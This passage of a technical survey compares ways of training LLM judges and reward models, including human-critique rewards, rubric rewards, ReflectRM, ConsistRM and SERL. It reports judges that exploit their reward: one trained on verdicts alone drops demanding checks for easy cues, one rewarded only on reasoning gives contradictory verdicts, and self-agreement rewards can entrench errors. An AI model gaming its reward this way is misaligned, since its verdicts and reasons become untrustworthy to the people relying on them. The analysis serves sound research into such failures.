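In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of preference pairs in which people explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 44% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On maths problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare.

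A critique counts as flawed here if it differs too much from the human one, so a judge that finds a valid reason the human left out may be marked down. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini matched the labels on 39 to 46 when it compared each critique with a human one, depending on how it measured similarity. Without a human critique, Gemini matched on 36 and GPT-5 mini on 24, so a developer can't rely on another model alone to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

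In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons. Each of 19 models listed its five main reasons for a verdict, and another model matched them one to one with the human reasons. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons it recovered. The best models reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

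In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each under 100 characters. o3 and o3-mini both picked the right answer. o3 noted that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product, while o3-mini praised the right answer for its emoji and for a heading claiming that the ads met the limit.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse:

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
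|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Stated reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge dropped demanding checks because relying on easier cues earned nearly the same reward. Part of the improvement in the last column is expected, because that judge was trained on the same kind of matching that the test uses. On creative writing, which had different annotators, it recovered only slightly more of the reasons humans gave than it had before training.

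### Rewarding reasons that match human ones

The judge in the last column earned

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. For each reason that matches a human one, the program calculates the share of matches in the list up to that point, adds these shares, and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29, so the judge earns more by putting the important reasons first.

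Wang, Wang and colleagues use a milder reward for their judge, RM-NLHF. A malformed output earns −1, a wrong verdict earns 0, and a correct verdict earns 1 + λR_process. R_process is 1 if the critique's core arguments are similar enough to the human ones, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The table compares the advantages in a group of seven, with λ set to 1 and the sound rollouts all earning the same rationale score:

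| Rollouts | Correctness reward | RM-NLHF | Product of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, with sound reasons | +0.63 | +1.03 | +1.15 |
| 2 right, with no matching reason | +0.63 | −0.17 | −0.87 |
| 2 wrong | −1.58 | −1.37 | −0.87 |

The product scores a correct verdict with poor reasoning the same as a wrong verdict, while RM-NLHF scores it between a wrong verdict and a well-reasoned correct one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) takes a similar approach to RM-NLHF when it builds training pairs from a judge's outputs. It scores each output as (O + λQ)/(1 + λ), where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, Q is the quality of the reasoning, and λ is below 1. A correct verdict therefore always ranks above a wrong one. When every verdict is correct, the ranking still separates good reasoning from bad, whereas a reward for correctness alone would provide no signal under GRPO.

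Both human-critique rewards produced more accurate judges than a correctness reward did in otherwise identical training. On JudgeBench, replacing the correctness reward with the product reward raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% and a 30-billion-parameter judge's from 75.7% to 82.0%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each difference. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. RM-NLHF's gain at 7 billion parameters was smaller. Its published average over seven benchmarks rises from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores listed for the full reward average 63.4%.

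The verdict still has to be part of the reward. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasoning, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted it.

Human critiques are expensive, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward on pairs that have only a label, and kept updating it as the judge changed. At 7 billion parameters, this made each training step take 26% longer. Rewarding critiques only on pairs with human critiques worked less well than ignoring critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses a small set of human critiques to supervise training on a larger set of labels.

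### Rewarding a rubric through the judge's verdict

Rubric-ARM, introduced earlier, tries to improve the criteria behind a verdict without any human explanations. The model that writes these criteria, or rubric, sees only the question and earns

R = 1 if the judge's verdict under the rubric matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Xu, Liu and colleagues train the judge and the rubric writer in turn, starting with the judge and holding one model fixed while the other learns. The judge produces one verdict per rubric, always choosing the most probable next token. Training the judge first gave an average accuracy of 74.8% over ten tests, compared with 72.4% when the rubric writer went first. The researchers attribute the difference to the less noisy signal from a better judge.

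An earlier system whose rubric writer and judge learned only by imitation scored 70.1%. The 4.7-point gain can't be credited to the rubric reward alone, because the judge was also trained with reinforcement learning.

The labels limit the risk that the two models will agree on wrong verdicts, because the models earn nothing just for agreeing. But like a reward for the verdict alone, the rubric reward can go to bad reasoning. An irrelevant rubric can still earn it half the time, when the verdict happens to be correct, and a rubric that favours a shortcut earns full reward wherever the labels favour the same shortcut. However, the rubric writer isn't shown the answers, so it can't tailor its criteria to a particular one.

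### Training a judge to compare its own analyses

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, train a judge on a second task, which is to say which of two analyses of the same pair is better. They build the examples as follows:

1. The untrained judge evaluates each preference pair eight times.
2. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, the program takes one analysis of each kind.
3. The analysis that led to the right verdict gets the label "better".

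The training set for the 4-billion-parameter judge has 13,692 ordinary preference pairs and 3,420 pairs of analyses. Qin and colleagues train on both with GRPO. They don't give a reward formula, but a correctness reward would fit both tasks, because each example has two options, one of which is labelled as the right choice.

This labelling can't detect a right verdict reached through a false claim. The 1900 rollout would count as the better analysis whenever the other analysis chose B. The judge could also solve the second task by deciding which answer is better and choosing the analysis that agrees. Qin and colleagues reply that the judge learns only to pick the more reasonable analysis, not to imitate a perfect one. That is plausible on average, since wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques in the HelpSteer3 measurements, but individual labels are still unreliable.

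At inference time, ReflectRM again produces eight analyses. It picks the one with the highest confidence, measured by the probabilities of its least certain tokens, and compares the other seven with it. The final verdict is a majority vote among the analyses it judges better than the most confident one. If there are none, or the vote is tied, ReflectRM also counts the most confident analysis's verdict.

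Qin and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter judge on five benchmarks. Its average position-consistent accuracy was 10.2 points higher than the untrained model's, while a baseline trained only on preference pairs gained 5.4 points. Training on the analyses accounts for 2.0 points of the 4.8-point difference, and the other 2.8 come from a longer inference procedure, which takes 15 runs per pair. With 15 runs and a majority vote, the baseline's single-order accuracy was 73.6%, against 76.4% for ReflectRM, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from the longer procedure. Qin and colleagues don't report position-consistent accuracy for the 15-run baseline.

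ReflectRM's reward depends on labels, so the model isn't directly rewarded for agreeing with itself. Its vote can still be wrong if all eight analyses make the same mistake.

### Rewarding self-agreement without labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels used in the reward with labels derived from the judge's own verdicts. The judge produces eight rollouts for each pair of answers, and each verdict counts as −1 if the judge prefers the first answer and +1 if it prefers the second. The program adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair earlier in training, and the sign of the sum is the new label. For example, if the judge prefers the first answer in five of the eight rollouts, the current average is −0.25. If the earlier average is +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the new label favors the second answer.

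A verdict that matches the label earns 1, and a mismatch earns −1. A matching verdict earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the other critiques in the group. If the sum is zero, every readable rollout earns 0. Malformed outputs earn −5.

When all eight verdicts match the label, the rewards differ only by that 0.1. If half the critiques earn it, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The judge then learns to write the critique it already writes most often, whether or not that critique is true.

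Majority voting can strengthen an error that the judge already tends to make, as can the reward based only on agreement across orders. If the judge is right in only 30% of its outputs on a pair, a majority vote over eight outputs is wrong about 81% of the time and right only 6% of the time.

Liang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this concern. The share of assigned labels that matched the human ones rose from 80.3% to 91.5% during training. They also retrained an 8-billion-parameter judge without the examples whose assigned labels were wrong, and its average score hardly changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. The errors seem to do little harm overall, though they may matter on the pairs that the judge gets wrong. The method still relies on some human labels, which Liang and colleagues used to remove pairs that the untrained judge got right in all eight outputs.

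Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, go further and have one model both write the answers and judge them. For each question, it writes four answers and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's share of wins determines its overall rank, with an adjustment that discourages long answers. For each comparison, the judge earns

R = 1 if the winner ranks above the loser overall, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they are level

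If an answer wins most of its comparisons but loses one to the answer ranked last, the judgment that produced the loss earns −1, even if it was the only accurate judgment.

Without the length adjustment, a judge that ranked answers alphabetically would earn 1 every time, so the reward would not correct it. A judge that always chose the second answer would also produce a perfectly coherent ranking if each pair appeared in only one order. When each pair appears in both orders, every answer wins half its comparisons, so all four tie and the judge earns 0. Consistent with this, the judge developed a preference for the second position when Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the answers in their experiments.

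Swapping the order of the answers and controlling for length deal with two known biases, but not with other consistent errors. The evidence on those other errors is indirect. SERL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's reward, the model reached 54.5%. Better judging may explain the difference, but Ou and colleagues don't report how accurate the model's verdicts were. They report the quality of its answers, as assessed by other language models.

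### Gains in consistency and gains in accuracy

ConsistRM's 4-billion-parameter judge gained 5.3 points in position-consistent accuracy on RewardBench and JudgeBench, compared with 1.4 for a baseline trained on human labels. Its gain in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, averaging 1.5 points over four benchmarks, almost the same as the baseline's 1.3. Liang and colleagues report a higher average of 2.4 points because they include a fifth benchmark, JudgeBench, where a pair already counts only if the judge is right in both orders.

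ReflectRM's accuracy also rose less than its consistency. On the four benchmarks where Qin and colleagues report both, the 4-billion-parameter judge gained 3.7 points in accuracy and 11.3 in position-consistent accuracy.

The two measures together show roughly what happened to pairs on which the judge used to contradict itself. The table assumes that accuracy would be about the same in either order. ReflectRM's consistency figures also come from samples of 1,000 pairs per benchmark, so its rows are approximate.

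| 4-billion-parameter judge | Right in both orders | Right in exactly one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four benchmarks** | | | |
| Untrained | 55.6 | 34.1 | 10.3 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 61.3 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| ReflectRM | 66.9 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| **RewardBench** | | | |
| Untrained | 69.7 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| Trained on human labels | 71.4 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| ConsistRM | 74.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 |

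On net, about three quarters of the contradictions that ReflectRM removed became correct verdicts in both orders, as did about four fifths of those that ConsistRM removed. For J1's swap reward on PPE, the share was about half.

ConsistRM also makes more consistent errors than the judge trained on human labels, by about 2 percentage points, or some 65 of RewardBench's roughly 3,000 pairs. ReflectRM makes no more of them than its baseline. The objection to self-agreement would lead us to expect errors of this kind, but on this benchmark the additional pairs that ConsistRM judges correctly in both orders outnumber the additional errors.
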